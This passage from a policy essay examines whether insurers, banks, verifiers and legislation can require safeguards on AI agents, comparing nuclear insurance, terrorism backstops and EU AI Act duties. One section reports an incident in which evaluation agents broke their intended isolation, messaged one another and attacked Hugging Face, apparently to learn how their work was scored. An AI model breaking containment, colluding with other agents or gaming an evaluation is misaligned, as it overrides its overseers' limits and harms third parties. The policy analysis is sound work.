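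Evasion was slow where few others could supply the missing service and somebody kept pursuing the evaders. It was faster when a government wanted the trade to continue. Japan could write a guarantee in weeks, but no government would do that for a seller of pirated software. An insurer's refusal also matters more if somebody else checks for insurance. Several European countries have begun to check tankers' insurance in the Baltic and North Seas, and they detained more than a dozen tankers in 2025 and 2026, according to *Russia's Shadow Fleet under Pressure*, from the Polish research institute PISM.

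### Models that anyone can download

Some AI companies let anyone download their models and run them on owned or rented computers. These companies can't see how people use the downloaded models or cut off access to them. The best downloadable models trail the best closed ones by months. If only the providers of closed models required safeguards, a deployer could avoid them by waiting a few months for a downloadable model with similar abilities. In this respect a model is more like a spammer's web address than a spammer's bank account, because replacements are cheap and plentiful.

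This gap may still be small among well-known products. Nearly all of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues studied run on three families of closed models. But a list of popular products leaves out agents that companies build for themselves, which are most likely to use a downloaded model.

The retailer couldn't escape every requirement by switching models. Its agent would still need a bank to pay suppliers, and the bank could cap the payments. If the retailer rents computers to run the model, the cloud company could also set conditions, though it would have trouble telling a payment agent from any other program. A downloaded model is a bigger problem when the harm needs no one else's cooperation, such as when a criminal uses an agent to write and send fraudulent emails from his own server.

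### Agents that staff install themselves

Suppose the retailer's managers decide to keep the clerk's approval step. The clerk is tired of reading invoices, so he installs a browser agent on his laptop and lets it log in with his password. No integrator set up the agent, and the payment system records each approval as the clerk's. When the insurer asks whether the retailer lets AI agents approve payments, the managers say no because they don't know about the agent. If the agent then approves a forged invoice, the insurer may dispute the claim because the answer was wrong.

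It is hard to say how common it is for workers to use AI without permission. Bonney and colleagues found workers using AI in more firms than had adopted it for a business function, but this doesn't show how many of those workers had permission. Managers can't report use they don't know about, and staff have little reason to admit to it.

Controls on the account would catch some of what controls on the agent miss. If every payment above $500 needs approval from two people, an agent with the clerk's password can't make such a payment alone. The retailer could also block unapproved software on its laptops, though the clerk might then use his own laptop. He would have less reason to if the retailer gave him an approved agent that sorted the invoices and left the approvals to him.

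### Firms that insure themselves

A large company can pay for most of its agents' mistakes itself, or insure against them through a captive, an insurance company that it owns. Either way, no outside insurer has to approve the agents, unless the captive buys reinsurance and the reinsurer asks about them. Requirements on insurers could therefore miss a large share of all agents, since large organisations are well ahead of smaller ones in scaling agents.

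But self-insurance doesn't always make a firm less safe. A company that bears its own losses from forged invoices has no insurance to make it careless. The Harvard hospitals owned their insurer and adopted monitoring standards for anaesthesia before most others did. Self-insurance is more worrying when an agent mainly harms other people, especially if they are unlikely to sue. It also keeps records of what went wrong inside one company, so a chain of forty shops can't learn from the mistakes of a chain of four thousand.

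Trout would bar "pure captives", insurers that cover only the company that owns them, from a compulsory insurance scheme for AI developers. Paying premiums to such an insurer mostly moves money within the same company.

AI developers already carry much of their own risk. CSIS reports that OpenAI's insurance is capped at roughly $300 million and that Anthropic is paying its $1.5 billion copyright settlement out of its own funds. An insurer that offers $300 million to a company facing possible claims in the billions can't demand much in return, because the company could reject the conditions and go without the cover.

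### Agents inside AI companies

When an AI company runs its own agents on its own computers, it acts as model provider, integrator and deployer. The agents may be very capable, because the company can use a model internally before releasing it.

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in this way. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation scored their work.

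Nothing in METR's account suggests that an insurer, a platform or any other outside intermediary had to approve the run, which was an evaluation of the kind that safety rules might well require. Hugging Face is a platform and could have refused the agents access, but they broke in instead of requesting it. An intermediary can stop an agent by refusing to cooperate only if the agent needs its cooperation. Otherwise, it has to rely on ordinary computer security.

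Outsiders also had little idea what had happened. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that before METR's review, people thought only one or two agents had carried out the attack. METR's review was limited too. Two of its staff and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could examine and could remove confidential details from the report. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to read them. METR says that, apart from what the report mentions, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

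METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. This would help other companies avoid the same mistakes, but an investigation comes after the damage. An insurer could act earlier by requiring, as a condition of cover, a test of the isolation between agents before each large run. A company that rents computers to AI developers could put the same condition in its contracts. Either would need to know about runs that the developer now has no reason to mention.

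### How much harm could a checkpoint prevent?

A simple formula shows how much these gaps matter:

Harm prevented = share of risk that passes the checkpoint × chance that it catches an unsafe deployment × share of refused deployments that don't go elsewhere

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI agents would cause $100 million of harm a year and that insurers start to test them. Deployments that would cause $60 million of that harm apply for insurance. The tests catch half of the unsafe ones, so insurers refuse deployments that would cause $30 million of harm. But 40% of those go ahead anyway, with a laxer insurer or none, and cause $12 million of harm. The tests therefore prevent $18 million of harm.

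| Case | Risk that passes | Unsafe deployments caught | Refused deployments that go elsewhere | Harm prevented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 60% | 50% | 40% | $18 million |
| Better tests | 60% | 80% | 40% | $29 million |
| Fewer alternatives | 60% | 50% | 10% | $27 million |
| Most risk stays outside | 20% | 50% | 40% | $6 million |
| Most risk stays outside, perfect checkpoint | 20% | 100% | 0% | $20 million |

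When most of the risk comes from deployments that bypass the checkpoint, even a perfect checkpoint prevents only slightly more harm than the mediocre one in the starting case. This can happen even when most deployments pass through it. If 60 of every 100 deployments apply for insurance, but the other 40 are six times as dangerous on average, the applicants account for only 20% of the risk. Such a difference is plausible because the deployers with the most to hide have the most reason to avoid insurers.

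The share that goes elsewhere could also be higher than 40%. In McCoy and colleagues' study, sellers were able to process a later order after 79% of the account closures that followed a complaint. If 79% went elsewhere, the requirements would prevent only about $6 million of harm in the starting case. Most retailers would give up sooner than a drug seller with no legal way to trade, but a retailer can find another insurer more easily than a drug seller can find another bank.

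The formula assumes that a refused deployment that goes ahead elsewhere does as much harm as it would have done without the refusal. If it does twice as much, for example because nobody monitors it any more, the $12 million grows to $24 million and the insurers prevent only $6 million of harm. If it does more than 2.5 times as much, the checkpoint increases total harm. The shadow fleet shows how this could happen, since some of the oil shipments that lost Western insurance now travel in older ships with doubtful cover. But some refused deployers will fix their agents and apply again, and the harm avoided by those fixes counts as prevented.

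The share of risk that passes through an intermediary depends on the kind of harm as well as on the intermediary. Nearly every mistaken payment goes through a bank, including payments made by a downloaded model or by the agent the clerk uses secretly, so a cap on payments at the bank could cover most of that risk. In the Hugging Face incident, almost none of the risk passed through anyone outside OpenAI who could have stopped the run, and stricter tests for retailers would not have changed that.

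### Losses that nobody can pay

Requirements on intermediaries can miss part of the risk even when a deployment passes every checkpoint. Suppose a software company with $20 million in assets runs an agent that has a 1% chance each year of causing $500 million of harm to other people. The expected harm is $5 million a year, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $200,000. A safeguard that removes the danger for $1 million a year would be well worth buying for society as a whole, but the company has no financial reason to buy it.

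An insurer likewise has little incentive to prevent losses above its policy limit. If it sells the company $25 million of cover, it expects to pay $250,000 a year for this danger and has little reason to insist on a $1 million safeguard. With a $500 million limit, it would expect to pay $5 million a year and would have a strong reason to insist. Specialist AI policies currently have limits far below $500 million. If limits were much higher, however, a correlated loss across many clients could bankrupt the insurer.

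When whoever causes an accident has neither money nor insurance, the victims can be left with the cost. In 2026 the *Caroline Bezengi*, a shadow tanker carrying 800,000 barrels of Russian crude, ran aground off a nature reserve in Oman. By August the oil slick covered almost 400 square kilometres (AlaaElDin, Saul and Abnett, 2026, *Oman Says Spill From Grounded Shadow Oil Tanker Covers 400 Square Kilometers*). FleetLeaks puts the cost of the clean-up at $200–500 million and says that the registered owner had already dissolved and no insurer had come forward. The usual $1 billion of cover would have been enough, but without it Oman will probably bear most of the cost. If a small company's AI agent leaked the private data of millions of people, those people could similarly be left to bear their own losses.

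## How could law turn an intermediary's choice into a safety duty?

No general law requires the retailer's bank to cap what an AI agent can pay, or requires the retailer to insure against harm its agent does to others. Lawmakers could change this in several ways, most of which governments have already tried in other industries.

| Design | What it could mean for AI agents | Existing example |
| --- | --- | --- |
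| Direct duty | An integrator must test an agent before switching it on | The American rule on brokers' market access |
| Compulsory insurance | An AI developer must hold cover for disasters | Nuclear power |
| Licensed verifiers | A state-approved body checks agents, and the law requires or rewards its approval | Federal vetting of anti-terrorism technology |
| Incident reporting | Companies report serious failures to a shared database | Pilots' reports of near misses |
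| Government backstop | The government pays for losses above a set amount | Terrorism insurance |

### Europe's duties along the supply chain

The European Union's AI Act puts direct duties on companies along an AI system's supply chain. In the Act, the "provider" is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The heaviest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, and AI built into some regulated products such as medical devices. Articles 23 to 26 deal with the other companies in the chain:

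| Article | Who | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 23 | Importers of systems from outside the EU | Check that the provider has assessed and documented the system; hold it back if it doesn't comply |
| 24 | Distributors, who make a system available in the EU | Check its safety marking and instructions; hold it back if it doesn't comply |
| 25 | Anyone who rebrands or substantially modifies a high-risk system, or gives another system a high-risk purpose | Take on all the provider's duties |
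| 26 | Deployers | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep logs for at least six months |

The retailer's payment agent would probably not be covered by any of these duties, because paying invoices and refunds isn't on the high-risk list. But if the retailer's integrator adapts a general office assistant to sort job applications, it gives the assistant a high-risk purpose. The integrator then becomes the provider under the rule summarised in the European Commission's *Article 25*. If the retailer instead commissions a new system for this and uses it under its own name, the retailer itself may be the provider under the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*. The retailer, a chain of forty shops, could then have to supply tests and documents that only its integrator knows how to produce.

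The Act applies to platforms less often. A marketplace that sells the hiring agent could count as a distributor, but a bank that carries out an agent's payments has no duty under these articles because it doesn't supply the agent.

The duties for stand-alone systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment known as the AI Omnibus took effect and moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products, FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives a date of 2 August 2028. Modulos, which sells AI governance software, says that systems on the market before the duties start stay exempt until their design changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. An integrator that launches its hiring agent in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for years, which gives it a reason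 to hurry the launch and postpone improvements.

A more basic objection is that the Act was designed for products with a fixed purpose, while an agent can take on new tasks every month. In June, CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) noted that EU officials were still writing guidelines on supply-chain duties and on what counts as a substantial modification. Integrators need that guidance to know whether switching an agent to a new model makes them the agent's provider.

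The Act does bind every integrator that sells in the EU, so a client can't switch to a laxer one. Companies that breach these articles risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A legislature could also choose duties that don't depend on what the agent is for, such as a payment cap, which works the same way whether the agent buys till rolls or pays suppliers.

### Why insurance needs liability

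A law requiring companies to insure their agents might achieve very little unless companies must also pay for the harm they cause, as Weil and Arnold (2025) explain in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, a set of comments on Californian policy proposals. Without that liability, a liability insurer has no claims to pay, and its premiums stop reflecting the risk.

Suppose the retailer's agent has a 2% chance each year of leaking customers' bank details, and a leak would cost the customers $1 million. A safeguard that halves the chance costs $4,000 a year. If customers can recover all their losses, the safeguard cuts the insurer's expected claims from $20,000 to $10,000, so the insurer can offer a discount that more than covers the safeguard's cost. If customers typically recover only a tenth, it cuts expected claims from $2,000 to $1,000, which saves less than the safeguard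 costs. The insurer then has no reason to ask for it, even if the law forces the retailer to buy the policy. This problem doesn't arise with forged invoices, because the retailer loses its own money.

The type of liability also affects what the customers must prove. Under negligence law, they must show that the retailer failed to take reasonable care, whereas under strict liability they need to show only that its agent caused the harm. *Insuring emerging risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends strict liability for some AI harms and compulsory insurance for some uses. Several of its co-authors work for a Japanese insurance group, which could gain from both.

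Trout prefers strict liability because courts usually judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry. An insurer that covers a whole industry can therefore limit claims by keeping the industry's standards low. Paying for research into a better safeguard would raise the standard that courts apply to all its clients.

Schwarcz and Wolff object that more liability may mainly lead companies to avoid lawsuits, with insurers supplying lawyers and symbolic safeguards. Strict liability partly addresses this problem, since hiding evidence of carelessness helps a company less when victims don't have to prove carelessness. But it doesn't help victims who never find out that an agent harmed them.

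### How nuclear insurance works

American nuclear power combines strict liability with compulsory insurance. In the 1950s, utilities would not build reactors without protection from ruinous claims, and insurers would not sell them enough cover. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which makes reactor owners responsible for harm to the public and takes away most of their legal defences after a severe accident. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), the money comes in layers:

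1. Each site must have the most liability insurance it can buy, currently $500 million.
2. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. This adds about $15 billion.
3. A 5% surcharge can raise the total to about $16.3 billion. Beyond that, Congress decides whether to pay more.

Suppose a reactor accident causes $3.5 billion of damage. Insurance pays the first $500 million, and the country's reactor owners split the remaining $3 billion, paying about $32 million per reactor. The owner of a well-run reactor in Texas therefore has a financial reason to worry about a badly run one in Ohio.

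The industry also polices itself. Each site must carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance for its own clean-up, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the NRC, the federal agency that licenses reactors. Only one company, a mutual called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, sells this insurance. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) reports that the mutual's members must join an industry institute that inspects plants and shares good practice. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took those warnings to the utility's board and the NRC, and the chief executive lost his job.

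No American accident has yet used the second layer. The insurance pools paid about $71 million over the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, and had money ready for evacuated families by the time the governor advised some of them to leave. These payments are good evidence that the scheme pays victims, but weaker evidence that insurance prevents accidents, because federal inspectors were also checking the same plants.

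Critics call the liability cap a subsidy because it spares the industry the full cost of the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, has caused more than $90 billion in public damage. Liability for a similar American accident would be limited to $47.8 billion. Trout replies that a company can't pay more than it owns, so a legal cap well above what it owns, together with compulsory insurance, would make more money available to victims than unlimited liability alone. That seems right about victims, but the cap would still subsidize the industry.

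*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes civilian nuclear power as the closest parallel to advanced AI, but CSIS is more doubtful. The United States has about a hundred reactors, in known places and under one regulator, while AI models run inside millions of business processes that share no regulator. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an insured "AI incident".

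The second layer would also be harder to copy. If five AI developers had to share a $15 billion layer, each could owe $3 billion. That might make them watch each other closely, but a single accident could bankrupt the weaker ones.

### A narrow mandate or a broad one

Trout compares two ways to make AI insurance compulsory:

| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must insure | Many developers and deployers | A few developers of the most advanced models |
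| Harms covered | Many kinds, mostly small and frequent | Named catastrophes, such as biological attacks or the failure of critical infrastructure |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers can add many | Insurers can't exclude the named catastrophes |
| Who may sell it | Almost any insurer, including a pure captive | Only financially strong insurers, and no pure captives |

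Trout expects the broad mandate to do little for safety. Insurers would compete on price, wait for claims before studying the risk, and exclude catastrophes from coverage. The largest AI companies would buy the required policy from their own captive insurers. Under the narrow mandate, an insurer would have so much money at stake with so few clients that it would be worth paying to study each one closely.

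But insurers may be unwilling to sell such a policy. They told Trout they might charge 6–10% of the policy limit each year for cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, and Trout expects the market to fail much beyond $500 million. At those rates, $300 million of cover would cost $18–30 million a year. By comparison, $500 million of cover for a site with one nuclear reactor costs about $1.1 million a year, or 0.2% of the limit.

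To prevent a de facto ban on AI development, Trout would encourage developers to form a mutual, which could return any surplus to them. If they refused, the government could force insurers to cover the risk together through a joint underwriting association, at higher prices. Trout's employer sells AI insurance, but a developers' mutual would presumably take over this part of the market, so the proposal doesn't obviously serve the company's interests.

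Insurers could also misjudge the danger. They have priced the risk of nuclear accidents fairly well, but few charged anything to cover terrorism before the attacks of 11 September 2001, which cost them $32.5 billion. Trout answers that governments didn't foresee those attacks either, and proposes requiring insurers to search regularly for new threats.

Another problem with a mutual of AI developers is that its members are rivals. Nuclear utilities mostly served separate areas, so they lost little by telling each other about a faulty valve. An AI company that tells its competitors how it made a model safer may also reveal how it made the model more capable. The mutual's own engineers could still inspect its members, provided the members couldn't overrule them.

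The narrow mandate would not apply to the retailer. Trout thinks ordinary accidents need less intervention, because customers leave companies whose products often fail. Customers notice a missing refund, but they may never learn which company leaked their bank details, so a small compulsory insurance policy for data leaks might still be worthwhile.

### Losses above every limit

Even a $2 billion policy would not cover the losses if a faulty model cost the economy $50 billion. Governments have covered the largest losses from other risks. Britain helped set up a terrorism insurance pool called Pool Re in 1993, after bombings by the Provisional IRA, and the United States passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002.

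CSIS proposes preparing a similar backstop for AI, layered like the nuclear scheme. It describes a sketch by Trout and colleagues in which private insurance pays about $500 million and the industry then pays up to a few tens of billions before the government pays anything. Developers would take less care if they expected a rescue, but they would lose a great deal of their own money before it came.

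The backstop would have an expected cost even if the government never had to pay, although CSIS says it would then cost nothing. For example, a 1-in-500 chance each year of having to pay $50 billion is an expected cost of $100 million a year. Developers would get the backstop free unless the government charged them for it. A charge that rose with the danger of a company's models would also reward safety, but officials would have to estimate that danger.

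The law would also have to define a covered disaster in advance. After the NotPetya cyberattack in 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers argued for years over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses. They settled in January 2024. CSIS wants the statute to specify the kind of model failure, the minimum loss and the official who certifies it.

### Verifiers with a public licence

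A government may know what it wants from AI agents but not how to test them. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposes that governments set the goals and require companies to buy supervision from licensed private regulators, which would compete to find better methods. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would make participation voluntary. Developers certified by a licensed body would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models.

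CSIS supports a version called independent verification organisations. The nonprofit Fathom developed this idea and also paid for CSIS's report. An older federal law, the SAFETY Act of 2002, similarly limits liability for anti-terrorism products that pass government vetting. American lawmakers are trying several versions for AI:

- **Connecticut** passed a law in June 2026 that lets the state license up to five verifiers from July 2027. Companies can choose whether to take part, and courts can consider the verification as evidence.
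- **Ohio** has a bill, still in committee in August, that would presume a verified company is not liable for the kinds of harm the verifier checked.
- **Congress** has a bipartisan draft that would require large developers of advanced models to hire a licensed verifier within a year and again every six months.

Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, which would recreate the conflict of interest seen at credit rating agencies. CSIS replies that verifiers would need a public licence, and that the Connecticut and Ohio measures ban verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check. These rules help, but a verifier would still depend on fees from the developers it checks.

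An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, suggests a stronger remedy. Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned pollution auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less. A state could assign, pay and check the verifiers of AI companies in the same way.

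Rewarding verification with legal protection can also weaken safety. A victim could overturn Ohio's presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the company had engaged in intentional misconduct, misled the verifier or concealed serious risks. Suppose a verified company carelessly removes a payment cap, and its agent then empties a customer's account. The customer could not win by proving carelessness alone. The company's insurer would expect fewer claims, so it would have less reason to insist on the cap. Weil and Arnold warn that such protections discourage every precaution the verifier doesn't require. Connecticut's approach is safer because a court can weigh the verification against everything else the company did.

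### Reporting failures first

Schwarcz and Wolff would start with mandatory incident reporting, which they think came twenty years too late for cyber incidents. Trout and colleagues and CSIS are far more hopeful about insurance, but they also want shared records of AI incidents.

CSIS proposes a voluntary database for routine failures and a legal duty to report severe ones in health care and critical infrastructure. The database would copy the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send that system tens of thousands of reports a year, partly because it removes their names and gives them some protection from punishment. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but it would not apply to the retailer.

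A useful report from the retailer would include the model, the tools its agent could use, and which safeguard failed or limited the loss. It should also give the number of payments the agent had handled, because ten bad payments out of 10,000 would justify a much higher premium than ten out of a million.

CSIS argues that companies can share reports of AI incidents more freely than reports of cyber incidents, because a report that an agent approved a fraudulent invoice gives attackers nothing useful. But if the report explains how the forger fooled the agent, other forgers could copy the method. The database's operators could first warn companies that use similar agents, then publish the details later.

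CSIS would also keep the mandatory reports out of lawsuits, so that companies report honestly. Victims could then lack evidence, and the insurer could receive no claims. A compromise would be to protect the report but let victims obtain the agent's original logs.

Reporting doesn't make anyone install a safeguard. Weil and Arnold point out that decades of clear science about climate change did not stop companies from selling fossil fuels. Still, reporting is cheap, and the data it produces would make each of the other designs work better.

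### American and Chinese policy on AI cover

American insurance regulators have mostly reacted to what insurers ask for. State commissioners approved many AI exclusions in 2026, and as of August the federal government had no policy on whether AI cover should grow or shrink. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, but it deals with insurers' own use of AI, including bias in their decisions, not with cover for their customers' agents.

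CSIS wants the association to bring state and federal officials together to recommend how broad exclusions should be and to map the gaps they leave. It would also set a deadline for insurers to say whether each policy covers AI. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, began doing this for cyber risk in 2019. Some insurers will respond by adding exclusions, but the retailer would at least know whether it is covered before its agent makes a mistake.

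Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two insurance law scholars, argued in May that fears about whether AI can be insured are exaggerated. They note that existing policies pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialist market to develop as one did for cyber risk. But the cyber insurance market took about twenty years to develop, and for most of that time it did little to improve security.

In March 2026, four Chinese government bodies issued 20 guidelines to expand insurance for science and technology, with AI among the priorities. Under the guidelines, reserves would support specialist insurance, starting with pilots in the regions around Beijing, Shanghai and the southern cities near Hong Kong. The state-controlled insurer PICC already sells some cover for copyright and reputation claims over AI-generated content.

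CSIS uses China to warn that America may fall behind. Chinese premiums for technology insurance reportedly grew by 44% in 2025, but that was before the guidelines were issued, and the figure covers much more than AI. As CSIS describes them, the guidelines are also meant mainly to speed up adoption. A state-owned insurer under orders to expand may hesitate to set strict conditions or refuse coverage.

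### Private rules and the public

An insurer that sets conditions for thousands of AI agents is making rules for people who never agreed to them, a problem CSIS acknowledges. Insurers are not democratically accountable and don't have to look beyond their own losses to the public interest. State regulators check that insurers can pay claims and treat customers fairly, but generally don't tell insurers which risks to cover.

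Suppose the retailer's insurer finds that refund fraud is more common in some neighbourhoods, and requires a clerk to check every refund there. Fraud falls, but honest customers in those neighbourhoods wait a week longer for their money. The insurer might also require software that records everything the clerk does on his computer. The customers and the clerk are not parties to the policy, and they may not know what it says. By contrast, the SEC had to publish a proposal, consider public comments and explain its decision when it wrote its rule for brokers.

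CSIS replies that the realistic alternative is often no rule, or one that is outdated by the time it passes. Congress debated cybersecurity from the mid-1990s but regulated only parts of it, such as health records and financial data. CSIS calls insurance "the only regulator that operated at the speed of the technology". Europe's postponed duties give this argument some support.

But cyber insurers were slow too. They became strict about basic controls only after the ransomware losses, and CSIS concedes that they never developed a good way to check their clients' security. Some legislatures moved faster. California passed its law on data thefts in 2002, and several states have already passed laws on advanced AI.

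Slow legislation explains why private rules appear, but that doesn't mean the rules serve the public. In the industries where insurers did the most for safety, a law usually supported their efforts. Officials also had a chance to reject the electrical code before it became law.

Private rules could become more accountable before there is a complete AI law. Insurers could publish their standard conditions, and regulators could review those that affect people outside the contract, as many states already review policy wording. Californians elect their insurance commissioner, so they could vote out one who approved bad conditions. A legislature could decide how much delay or surveillance is acceptable and leave only the technical methods to insurers and verifiers.

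Trout accepts that effective private regulation could leave governments with little expertise of their own. If insurers and verifiers employed nearly everyone who could test an agent, officials would struggle to tell whether the tests were good. As a small precaution against this, Connecticut requires its state university to evaluate the verifier pilot and recommend whether to make it permanent.
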